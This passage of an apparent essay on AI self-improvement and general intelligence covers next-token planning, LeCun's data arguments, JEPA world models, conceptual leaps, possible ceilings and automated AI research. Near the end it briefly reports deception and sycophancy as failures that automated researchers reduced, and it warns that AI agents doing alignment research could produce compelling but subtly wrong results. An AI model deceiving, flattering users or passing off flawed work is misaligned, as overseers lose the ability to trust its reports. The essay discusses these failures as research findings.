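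Tsilivis and colleagues found similar behaviour when they trained Llama models on school maths problems. Their transformers were large and deep enough to solve the bit problem without writing out the steps, but learning to do so would have taken an unreasonable number of examples. Reinforcement learning avoided this by training the model to write out the steps. It would have failed if the model had never produced a correct method, or had produced one too rarely to be found.

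### Does next-token training prevent planning?

LeCun's formula assumes that training produces a model that is nearly always right about the next token. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a simple task for which training doesn't produce such a model. In the task, several roads lead out from a central town, and each passes through a few other towns without meeting another road. The model gets a shuffled list of road segments and a destination, and has to write the route from the central town. The easy method is to start at the destination and work backwards.

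In standard next-token training, the model receives the correct beginning of the route when it predicts each town. It can find every town after the first without planning, by looking up the segment that starts at the previous one. Once it has learned this shortcut, it can learn to look ahead only from predicting the first town, which isn't enough. With five roads to choose from, the trained models chose the right one about 20% of the time, no better than guessing. Both transformers and another type of network failed this way, although they fitted their training data perfectly. When the researchers reversed the routes so that they began at the destination, even models trained from scratch learned the task.

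If a model guesses which road to take, a verifier could help by having it try one road after another until it finds the right one, which would take three attempts on average. But a task with twenty such choices in a row would take about 48 trillion attempts on average if the verifier could check only the final result. The model would then need to plan ahead, or the verifier would need to check each choice separately.

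*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) extends the criticism to simple creative tasks in which a model should settle on a hidden plan before it starts writing. However, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) showed that small changes let models learn the route task with ordinary next-token training. One change hid or replaced some of the earlier towns during training, so the model had to look more than one segment ahead. This refutes the claim that next-token training can't teach the task at all, but the methods worked less well with more or longer roads.

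Other researchers changed the training data or the objective. In *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), inserting future goals into the training text helped models find longer routes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports nearly 100% success with an objective that also makes the model predict its own future internal state. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) found that next-token training begins to teach a model planning on a similar task that lacks the shortcut, but training it to predict several tokens at once works better. So Bachmann and Nagarajan identified a real weakness in a training method, but developers can change the method and still have the model write one token at a time.

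Models that reason before answering can also find the route by writing it backwards first and then copying it in the right order. Reinforcement learning also removes the shortcut, because the model has to continue from its own first choice without seeing the correct one. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to ordinary text by having the model reason about what comes next and rewarding it when its prediction is right.

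These remedies are harder to apply where no program can recognise a good plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that models trained on novels learn to write plausible endings without learning to plan the backstory that makes an ending work. They didn't test this and acknowledge that it would be hard to test.

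## Can a system trained mainly on text learn what general intelligence needs?

Language models have learned a great deal from text, including something about the physical world, but nobody has shown that text can teach everything general intelligence requires. LeCun argues that it can't, because a small child takes in as much data by eye as the largest models get from text. That comparison alone proves little, because the number of bytes doesn't measure how much can be learned from them. Three other gaps look more serious: models mostly stop learning once training ends, they need far more examples than people do, and they may be unable to invent new concepts. Mathematical work in late 2026 has narrowed the third gap considerably but left the other two largely unchanged.

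### The data in a childhood

IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) gives LeCun's arithmetic from an interview clip that people were sharing in November. A typical large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. At about 3 bytes per token, that makes 60 to 90 terabytes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

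$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\ \text{MB} \approx 115\ \text{TB}$$

LeCun rounds both figures to 100 terabytes and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. On this view, text captures only a narrow, abstract part of what people know, so models trained on it lack intuitions about physics, causes and space.

The numbers were very different when LeCun made the same argument in 2024, as *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* records:

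| Version | Text | Vision by age four | Vision divided by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20 TB | about 1,000 TB, at 20 MB a second | 50 |
| 2026 | 60 to 90 TB | 115 TB, at 2 MB a second | 1.3 to 1.9 |

Training sets had grown in the meantime, but the gap shrank mostly because the estimate of how much data the eyes send to the brain fell tenfold. LeCun drew the same conclusion from a 50-fold gap and from almost no gap, so his conclusion can't depend much on the size of the gap.

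### Why volume is a poor measure

By LeCun's count, a child who stares at a white wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes of visual data, but the child learns almost nothing from it. Text is repetitive too, so compressing the visual data and the text before comparing them would be fairer, but nobody knows how far each would shrink without losing something a learner needs. Some repetition is useful. A child may learn that a cup is one solid object by seeing it from a thousand slightly different angles.

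Text is also condensed. "Unsupported objects fall" is 24 bytes, as much data as the optic nerves carry in 12 microseconds, while a baby may need months of watching to learn the same thing. But the sentence doesn't cover where a cup will land after a nudge or how hard to squeeze a ripe tomato, and people rarely write such things down because everyone knows them.

Children who are blind from birth are a more direct problem for the argument. They get none of the 115 terabytes of visual data and still grow up with general intelligence, so that data can't be necessary, at least for a learner who can touch, hear and move about.

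Developers can also add the missing data by training on video. V-JEPA 2, a model from LeCun's former employer Meta, trained on over a million hours of video, more than 60 times the number of hours a four-year-old has been awake. It still understands the world less well than a four-year-old does. This is evidence against data volume as the explanation for the gap, but it also suggests that video alone won't close it.

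LeCun's literal claim is about text alone, and the leading AI models no longer learn only from text. Gemini, for example, also trains on images and video, and reinforcement learning lets models learn from the results of what they do. World Labs went further with *Atlas* (2026), a model it trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D scenes. Atlas is still autoregressive, meaning it generates what comes next from what came before, so an objection to text-only training doesn't automatically apply to autoregressive models.

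### Predicting states instead of pixels

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is pursuing a different approach at a new company, AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He wants to build world models, which predict how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions.

One way to do this is to predict the next frame of a video pixel by pixel. LeCun thinks this fails because most of the detail in a scene is unpredictable and unimportant. For example, nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and a model trained to predict this will waste capacity or produce a blurry image. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts an abstract description instead. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and the model predicts the list for the next moment. The list can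 omit details such as the movement of each leaf.

There is an easy way for such a model to cheat. If the encoder gave every image the same list, every prediction would be perfect and useless. Training therefore needs a second term to prevent this. For the simplest case, Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, analyse an objective of the form

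$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert^2 + \Omega(f)$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, and $x$ and $x'$ are two related views, such as two photographs of one scene. The first term makes their descriptions similar, and $\Omega$ penalises an encoder that makes all descriptions similar.

The largest JEPA predictor so far controls robots. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of robot video. To act, the system goes through four steps:

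1. The encoder describes the current camera view and a picture of the goal.
2. The model predicts the description that would follow from each of many possible sequences of actions.
3. A search procedure finds the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal.
4. The robot acts, looks again and repeats the search.

As computing power increased, prediction error fell at a predictable rate and the robots succeeded more often. In simulation, only models with 2 billion parameters or more could solve tasks that involved interacting with objects. On a real robot arm, larger models were better at grasping, lifting and placing things, while smaller ones often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were holding.

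Predicting descriptions also saves time. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, reports that an earlier model of this kind takes about 16 seconds to plan an action, while planning with generated pixels takes about 4 minutes. But 16 seconds is still much too slow to catch a falling glass.

RoboJEPA is also autoregressive, in that it feeds each predicted state back in to predict the next one. Its errors can therefore build up over a long plan, much as LeCun says they do in language models. Zholus and colleagues reduce this buildup by also training the model on its own predictions. Their solution is sensible, but the need for it suggests that compounding errors are a general problem of prediction rather than one specific to language models.

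These results are promising for robotics but far from general intelligence. Tech Times describes preprints from LeCun's circle in which current models remain brittle. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) quotes an AMI Labs executive as saying in September that the company was still in a "research and building phase".

Ordinary language models have also started to control bodies. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave several of them ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models know nothing about physics or space. The result doesn't show that the model has a toddler's physical competence, because it failed 39 episodes even though simulators leave out much of what makes the real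 world difficult. It also doesn't show which approach is better, because RoboJEPA was tested on different tasks with different robots.

### What text contains about the visible world

Some of the best evidence that text holds visual knowledge comes from LeCun's own work with Balestriero, which compared how text models and an image model organise the same material. They used 1,024 pictures with matching texts. For each picture, they found the ten others that the image model treats as most similar, did the same for its text with a text model, and counted how many appeared on both lists. Chance would give about 0.1 out of ten on average. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, scored 1.5, while a JEPA with 109 million parameters, trained only on text, scored 1.8.

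They attribute the difference to what each model learns to connect. Next-token prediction connects the beginning of a document with its continuation, which shares the writer's vocabulary and style as well as the subject, whereas two captions by different people share little except the scene. Training on such caption pairs took 42 times fewer samples than next-token prediction on the same texts to match the image model equally well.

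Balestriero and LeCun present this as a case against next-token prediction, and it is a good one on this measure. But it also weakens the case against training on text. One could object that the texts were unusually visual because they came from web images. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up, answers that objection with a JEPA of the same size trained on Wikipedia. That JEPA matched the image model better than any of the language models compared, the largest of which had 284 billion parameters.

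An overlap of 1.8 out of ten is still small. It also concerns which scenes resemble one another, and a model could get that right without knowing what happens when someone pushes a vase off a shelf.

The same follow-up suggests that the two approaches may end up in one system. It puts a JEPA's descriptions of an input into the prompt of a language model whose weights stay fixed. On physical simulations and recordings of brain activity during sleep, the combination beat models trained directly on paired examples.

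### Learning after training ends

A person who starts a new job gets better at it for years. A language model's weights usually stay the same while people use it, so it can learn on the job only through what it reads, including its own notes. GPT-5 lost most of the points for long-term memory on Hendrycks's scale because of this limitation.

Notes help an agent remember, but they accumulate. An agent that writes 2,000 tokens of notes every working day has about 500,000 after a year, and has to reread them or guess which ones matter. People can remember how to do their jobs without rereading notes every day. In an interview reported by 新浪网's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, said that long inputs won't solve this, and that agents also need memory, consolidation and a way not to forget. The obvious remedy is to keep training the weights on each day's experience. Its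 main difficulty is forgetting, because new training tends to overwrite what the model learned before.

However, some world models already adapt after training. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes one, co-developed by LeCun, that adapts while planning when the lighting changes or an object weighs less than expected. Adapting to changes like these is easier than learning a profession.

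Large projects also show how much a system whose weights don't change can do with external storage. The first computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's Claude helped produce in November, had 17 million lines. At ten tokens a line, that is 170 million tokens, probably far more than the model could read at once. The model could still work on the proof because a proof checker guarantees each finished piece, so nobody has to remember why it is true. Few jobs divide into pieces that can be checked separately like this, and tacit knowledge of a client or a laboratory is much harder to put in a file.

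The self-improvement loop may slowly narrow this gap even if no model ever learns continually, because each generation can train on records of what earlier ones did. The series of models then learns from experience, with a delay equal to the time between training runs. That delay is acceptable for learning chemistry but not for a job that requires remembering yesterday's meeting.

### Learning from few examples

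*AI Learning Efficiency* makes nearly the opposite complaint to LeCun's, that models train on far more language than children hear. A child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would hear about 105 million words by the age of four, and the true number is probably far lower. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens gets about 190,000 times as much language.

So critics say both that models get too little data and that they need too much. LeCun's comparison works only if the child's 115 terabytes of vision count as training data, but then the child isn't especially efficient. Both complaints can be right only if seeing the world makes language much easier to learn. In that case, a model that was first trained on enough video should need far fewer words. Researchers could test this, and the result would be better evidence than any comparison of bytes.

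A common reply is that evolution did the pretraining for humans, but the size of the genome limits how much this can explain. Its 3 billion letters fit into 750 megabytes, about a hundred-thousandth of a modern text training set, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. Evolution could hardly have stored the equivalent of the internet there, but it could have stored a very good method of learning, which critics think models lack.

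Method may also explain part of the gap for AI, since Balestriero and LeCun got their 42-fold saving by changing the training objective while keeping the same texts. But their approach has no obvious advantage over language models in learning to control a body. RoboJEPA trained on 15,022 hours of video, close to the number of hours a four-year-old has been awake, and its encoder had already learned from a huge amount of other video. A four-year-old can do far more than the grasping, lifting and placing that RoboJEPA learned.

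A trained model often needs only a few examples in its prompt to learn a new task. This is real learning from little data, though it works best for tasks that resemble something in the training set. How much the gap matters depends on the threshold for general intelligence. If the threshold is a test of existing skills, inefficient learning only increases the data and compute needed to reach it. Chollet, however, defines intelligence as efficiency at learning unfamiliar tasks, and none of the results below measure that directly.

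### Can models make conceptual leaps?

The most discussed argument about originality is *LLMs can’t jump*, by Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind. Zahavy follows the philosopher C. S. Peirce in dividing reasoning into three kinds. If the rule is that rain makes streets wet, deduction is concluding from rain that the street is wet. Induction is learning the rule from many rainy days. Abduction is guessing from a wet street that it rained, or inventing a new rule to explain something surprising. Zahavy accepts that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but holds that they are "structurally incapable" of the abduction behind great scientific inventions.

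Zahavy argues that induction couldn't have led Einstein to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, because the data gave almost no reason to look for a new theory. Newton's theory was very accurate, and physicists blamed its one known failure, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had hardly any error to reduce. Einstein couldn't have deduced the theory either, because he first needed the axioms to deduce it from. In Zahavy's account, Einstein imagined how it would feel to fall freely, or to stand in an accelerating box in space, and realised that acceleration and gravity would be indistinguishable. Language models have no such sensations to simulate, so Zahavy proposes giving them interactive world models.

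The claim that there was no error signal is too strong even on Zahavy's own account. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, which conflicted with newer field theories, and Zahavy thinks a modern AI could plausibly spot that kind of contradiction. He also thinks the AI could derive the final equations if someone supplied Einstein's assumptions. The missing step is then choosing the assumptions, and it isn't obvious that this requires a body.

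In *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, Balani and Panda (2026) give a counterexample from 1900 to the idea that such a leap requires embodiment. Classical physics predicted that a hot object would radiate infinite energy, which was absurd. Max Planck solved the problem by assuming that energy comes in packets of size $E = h\nu$, where $\nu$ is the frequency of the radiation and $h$ is a constant. This step did not require imagining a bodily experience such as falling off a roof. Balani and Panda are still sceptical of language models, but their reason is that being wrong has no physical consequences for a model. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) also questions the need for embodiment.

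Experiments have tested smaller leaps than Einstein's, with mixed results. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tested whether models can abandon a standard answer when the stated constraints rule it out. The three models available through commercial interfaces did so correctly in 159 of 162 attempts, so they don't just repeat the most familiar continuation. But the researchers supplied the constraints, whereas Einstein had to find his own. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) tested whether models can infer the hidden explanation for behaviour they observe and, as its title indicates, found that they can't.

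### Hassabis's test

Hassabis has proposed testing a model's originality by training it only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. He sees this as a way to recognise AGI, which he now expects within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon'*.

AI Productivity reports that a hobbyist named Hla tried a small version of this, training a model with 3.3 billion parameters on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 and then giving it the experimental results that led to modern physics. According to Mentat, the model produced flashes of the right idea and then explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers.

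The experiment is very weak evidence about the best models, because Hla's model was trained on about a thousandth as much text. A failure on this test would also be hard to interpret even for a better model. Much less text survives from before 1911 than exists today, so a model that failed might lack originality or might need more examples than the period can supply. A success would be much more informative, provided that the training data contained no later physics.

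The bar is also extraordinarily high. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed, and they all had general intelligence.

### What the mathematics of 2026 changes

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude and described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Two weeks later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026). The model constructed "exotic" spheres, spaces that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

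The hard part of proving both theorems was finding definitions, constructions and intermediate claims that made a proof short enough to discover, and the best mathematicians had failed to do this for generations. Both theorems follow from axioms that mathematicians already accept, but so does every provable theorem, so this doesn't show that deduction alone was enough to find the proofs. A program that listed all possible proofs in order of length would eventually find them, but it would take far too long to be practical. Zahavy also says that mathematics needs the abductive leap, with abstract structures in place of physical sensations. If so, these results are strong evidence against the claim that language models can't make that leap.

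*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) distinguishes four routes to new mathematics. A system that succeeds by one route may not succeed by the others, let alone in physics.

People had posed both problems long before, and the originality gap remains widest in posing problems. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) observes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Hassabis similarly said in June that the next hurdle for AI was to ask questions instead of answering them. One of the month's AI-assisted results that VentureBeat lists, a candidate framework for quantum gravity, is closer to what Zahavy had in mind. Its value depends on whether it describes nature, which a proof checker cannot determine.

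These results don't narrow the other two gaps much. The models had trained on an enormous amount of mathematics, so the proofs aren't evidence of efficient learning. The proofs also don't show that working on them added lasting knowledge to a model's weights.

### Guesses and slips

Models of the same generation still often fail to recognise what they don't know. In a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, described in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, but only 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

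The rates range from 4% to 59% among models that all learned largely from text, so learning from text doesn't make such guessing inevitable. Developers can evidently train models to decline more often. A low rate doesn't prove self-knowledge, though, because a model that declined every question would score 0%.

Models also make mistakes on easy questions. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, in which Google DeepMind repeats and varies simple everyday tasks. The best models solved nearly every type of task at least once, but none of the 18 got everything right every time. People make such mistakes too, so general intelligence can't require a perfect record. Still, the contrast with the Riemann hypothesis suggests that a proof checker made up for a good deal of unreliability.

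### Has general intelligence already arrived?

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, thinks that general intelligence, in the common-sense meaning of the term, already exists. There is a good case for this. Someone in 2015 who heard of a machine that could discuss almost any subject, write software, control a simulated body and help to prove the Riemann hypothesis would probably have called it generally intelligent, regardless of how it stored memories.

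LeCun disagrees. In a July talk described in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he said language models are useful, handle symbols well and pass exams, but won't lead to real intelligence. He expects real intelligence to require a system that understands the physical world as a child or an animal does.

They could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about this, because they put the threshold in different places. Other definitions put it elsewhere again:

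| What counts as general intelligence | What still seems to be missing |
|---|---|
| Wide-ranging ability at intellectual tasks | little, apart from reliability |
| Full marks in all of Hendrycks's ten areas | lasting new memories, judging by GPT-5's score |
| Chollet's human-like efficiency at learning unfamiliar tasks | the ability to learn from far fewer examples |
| Hassabis's full range of human cognitive abilities | new theories on the scale of relativity |
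| LeCun's understanding of the physical world | dependable action in unfamiliar surroundings |

The choice also affects what to expect from self-improvement. If Wilson is right, AI has already reached general intelligence through a finite amount of progress, so it did not need unbounded growth. If LeCun is right, a self-improvement loop that only made language models better at language could run indefinitely without reaching general intelligence.

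## Where might improvement stop, and could an AI build a successor without its own limits?

Nobody knows where AI improvement will stop. Human brains show that physics allows general intelligence, but not that neural networks trained by today's methods can reach it. If language models can't reach it, they might still build a system that can, because they can write and test code for a different kind of system. But they may fail if choosing what to build takes the ability they lack. So far, AI agents do research well when a benchmark can score the results, and much less well when they have to judge which ideas are worth trying.

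### Six possible ceilings

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists six kinds of limit that could halt a self-improvement loop. Here they are from lowest to highest, with a judgement on whether each is above the human level:

| Source of the limit | Why improvement would stop | Above human level? |
|---|---|---|
| The starting system | it can't fix its own flaws, or grows too complex to improve | unknown |
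| Training data | the data lacks what some skills require | unknown for existing data |
| The algorithmic paradigm | even the best neural network uses computing power poorly | unknown |
| The hardware paradigm | even the best silicon chip falls far short of what physics allows | probably |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | energy and matter are finite | yes |
| Intelligence itself | even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can't predict chaotic systems | yes |

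A self-improvement loop stops at the lowest ceiling that applies to it. Ord warns that discussions of self-improvement sometimes assume only the highest ceiling matters, and so treat the final system as all-knowing. Loops that start from different systems could also stop at different levels.

The starting system might struggle with its own growing size or complexity long before it got near any optimum. For example, an agent that kept adding to its own code might reach a point where every change broke something else and repairs took all its effort. A system may also need some minimum capacity before self-improvement can begin. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) asks what capacity a system needs for its improvements to compound instead of degenerating. But the starting system's limits are the easiest to overcome, since people can start again from a better one, as AI companies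 do with each new model.

Existing training data leaves out much of what people know, especially knowledge that is hard to put into words or specific to one workplace. A very intelligent system could therefore still lack skills that it had no way to train. A system that can gather its own data has a higher ceiling, because it can learn from the same world people do. However, greater intelligence doesn't always make gathering data much faster. For example, a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years still takes five years with a more intelligent designer. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the case for an intelligence explosion, points out that the difficulty of getting better data and hardware depends partly on the environment.

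LeCun, Chollet and Zahavy argue mostly about the ceiling of current algorithms, and at least one informed guess about it was wrong. ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle tests that Chollet created, expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people in ARC-AGI-3, where players explore unfamiliar environments to learn how they work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra matched and surpassed human efficiency by this measure. The measure is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than most tests are, but it counts only actions inside the environment, not the enormous amount of training beforehand. ARC Prize's level-by-level comparison also covers only the levels that Astra completed.

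### What the brain shows

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than most laptops use, so general intelligence is physically possible on very little power. The two highest ceilings can't be below the human level, because they apply to brains too.

The other four ceilings don't apply to brains. A brain isn't a silicon chip or an artificial neural network, it learns from a body's experience, and it starts from what evolution supplied. So its existence can't show that a particular chip, algorithm or dataset is good enough. Similarly, birds showed that heavy objects can fly, but for centuries nobody could build an aeroplane.

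Rough estimates suggest that silicon isn't the obstacle. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note, puts a lifetime of human learning at about $10^{24}$ operations. Spread over 30 years, that is about $10^{15}$ operations per second, so the brain, which runs on 20 watts, performs about $5 \times 10^{13}$ operations per joule. Forethought estimates that today's chips perform $10^{13}$, a fifth as many, and cites an Epoch AI estimate that the current way of making chips leaves room for a 200-fold improvement. The best such chips would then perform nearly 40 times as many operations per joule as the brain.

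Estimates of how many operations the brain performs are very uncertain, and one operation on a chip may achieve less than one in a brain. But even if the comparison overstates chips' performance by a factor of ten, the hardware ceiling is still above the human level. It is harder to know whether anyone can find suitable algorithms.

### How much room is left in software?

Forethought estimates that better software could multiply effective compute by about $10^{12}$, drawing on work by Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The estimate has four steps:

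1. A lifetime of human learning takes about $10^{24}$ operations.
2. GPT-6, which didn't exist yet, would take about $10^{29}$ to train, if the jump from GPT-4 matched the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
3. If operations are equally useful in both, people learn about $10^5$ times more efficiently than GPT-6.
4. Something could learn more efficiently than people. They spend little of their lives in focused study, their learning material could be much better, and evolution designed their brains by blind search under biological constraints. Davidson and Houlden estimate that these factors add another $10^4$ to $10^{10}$.

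Multiplying the last two gives a range of $10^9$ to $10^{15}$, with $10^{12}$ in the middle. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year. At that rate, catching up with human learning would take about ten years, and using up all the room for improvement would take about 25.

The first factor of $10^5$ at least has a working example, although the comparison is a bit unfair to AI, because a model like GPT-6 learns about thousands of professions and a person learns one or two. The rest is mostly informed guesswork. One author commented that the basic method was to interview people about possible gains beyond the brain and how big they guessed those would be, then have others review the results. The author agreed that the true uncertainty is far wider than their model allowed for.

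Large gains in efficiency don't guarantee large gains in ability, either. In the earlier example, every tenfold increase in effective compute added 5 points to a system that started at 60. Twelve such increases would take it to 120, well past the threshold of 100. If each added only 3 points, better software would take the system to 96 at most.

Better chips could then make the difference. Forethought thinks chip technology could contribute another factor of about $10^6$ before it approaches Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. At 3 points per tenfold increase, that would bring the system to 114. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* argues that AI that also designs chips might sustain rapid progress even if AI-written software alone can't. Improving chips this way is slower, though, and none of these gains would help with an ability that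 doesn't improve with effective compute.

### Could language models design their own replacement?

Even if the critics are right that no language model can ever be generally intelligent, language models might still be able to build something that is. Evolution had no intelligence and produced people, and the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue would have lost to it. A designer needs a way to produce candidates and a way to tell which are better, and it can have both without having the ability it wants to create.

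The limits that critics describe apply to what a language model learns and how it generates text, but they don't obviously restrict the programs it can write. The training code for a JEPA, the kind of world model that LeCun thinks should replace language models, is ordinary software, so a language model might help to build one. It could write a new version, train it on video and measure how well it predicts what happens next. The new system would learn from the video instead of from the language model's output, so Zenil's argument against closed self-training wouldn't apply. Building it wouldn't require a great conceptual leap either, because LeCun and others have already published the basic idea.

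The successor inherits a limit only if the research itself needs the missing ability. It probably doesn't need two of the abilities discussed earlier, lasting memory and fast learning. A program can test memory by teaching a system new facts and quizzing it days later, and test learning speed by counting how many examples the system needs to reach a given score. A language model could therefore recognise a system that does both better, because running these tests requires neither ability.

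Judgement and the invention of concepts are harder, because no program can score them reliably. A model with poor judgement may also fail to detect poor judgement in its successor. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a similar danger in using AI agents for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of that work is hard to check, so the agents' results could look compelling but contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. A self-improvement loop with this problem could stop improving without its operators realising.

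People can also confine a self-improvement loop to the current paradigm. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects that in self-play and evolutionary loops, people still define the search space and the measure of success. If the search space contains only variations on the transformer, even a perfect search won't find anything else. An agent that can write any program doesn't have this restriction, but nearly all possible programs are useless, so it needs some way to decide which to try.

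### What poor judgement costs

Suppose that one research direction out of 64 leads to a better kind of AI, and only a full test can show which. A judge compares the directions in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the overall winner gets the test. The right direction has to win six comparisons. If the judge chooses correctly with probability $p$ each time, the right direction gets the test with probability $p^6$. When a test fails, the tournament starts again with fresh judgements, so finding the right direction takes $1/p^6$ tests on average:

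| Judge's accuracy | Tests needed with 64 directions | Tests needed with 1,024 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 64 | 1,024 |
| 60% | 21 | 165 |
| 77% | 5 | 14 |

Real judges tend to repeat their mistakes, so starting again would help less than it does in this example. Still, the example shows that a loop can make up for weak judgement with more tests, if it can run enough of them. Running 21 half-hour tests on one chip takes less than half a day, but 21 three-month training runs, one after another, take more than five years. The better judge would need a little over a year of such runs.

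A new paradigm could easily need large experiments to show its value. Developers have spent years tuning transformers, so a better design might look worse in its first small tests. Language models would then, in practice, build successors with the same limits, even though they could write the code for a system without them.

### Evidence on research judgement

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview Wiblin recorded in July 2026, lists "Assuming AI research is just hill-climbing" as a common mistake. Hill-climbing means making repeated small changes that raise a score, and the best results for AI researchers so far have come from it.

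In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), AI agents tried to reduce ten measurable failures in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). According to Anthropic, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked the benchmark scores and tried again, many times. The agent was not allowed to copy behaviour from itself or a stronger model.

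The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

The contest was unequal because the people had only one attempt to propose a method, while the agents could learn from many. But the agents would also work that way in practice, and the result shows that tests that are easy to run can replace much expert guidance. This applies only where a benchmark captures the goal. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that its evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

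Models do much worse when they have no benchmark to optimize against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experts prefer. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. On the 92 pairs of proposals in the final test, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60% of the time, while other experts would agree an estimated 77% of the time.

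The human figure is less impressive than it looks because the test includes only pairs where a researcher was confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so the test measures only agreement with experts, and a model with better judgement than theirs would lose points for disagreeing with them.

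The models' scores are uncertain too. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from guessing. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned longer. They also found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. So part of the gap may come from a misunderstanding of the task that developers could fix.

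Strength at other tasks doesn't guarantee a good score. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, though Baig and colleagues note that both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. More encouragingly, METR found that models are getting better at designing evaluations.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a more realistic test from the summer. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference, before the papers were public. Human researchers then graded the agents' work. The agents could handle the engineering, but they made poor use of feedback and kept going when an approach had obviously failed. Better judgement about when to give up would have helped even if the agents could have run unlimited tests.

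None of these studies asked agents to invent a new kind of AI, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a successor would inherit language models' limits. They suggest that current agents could help a lot once someone has chosen a direction and a way to measure progress, but that the agents can't yet choose either reliably.

### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

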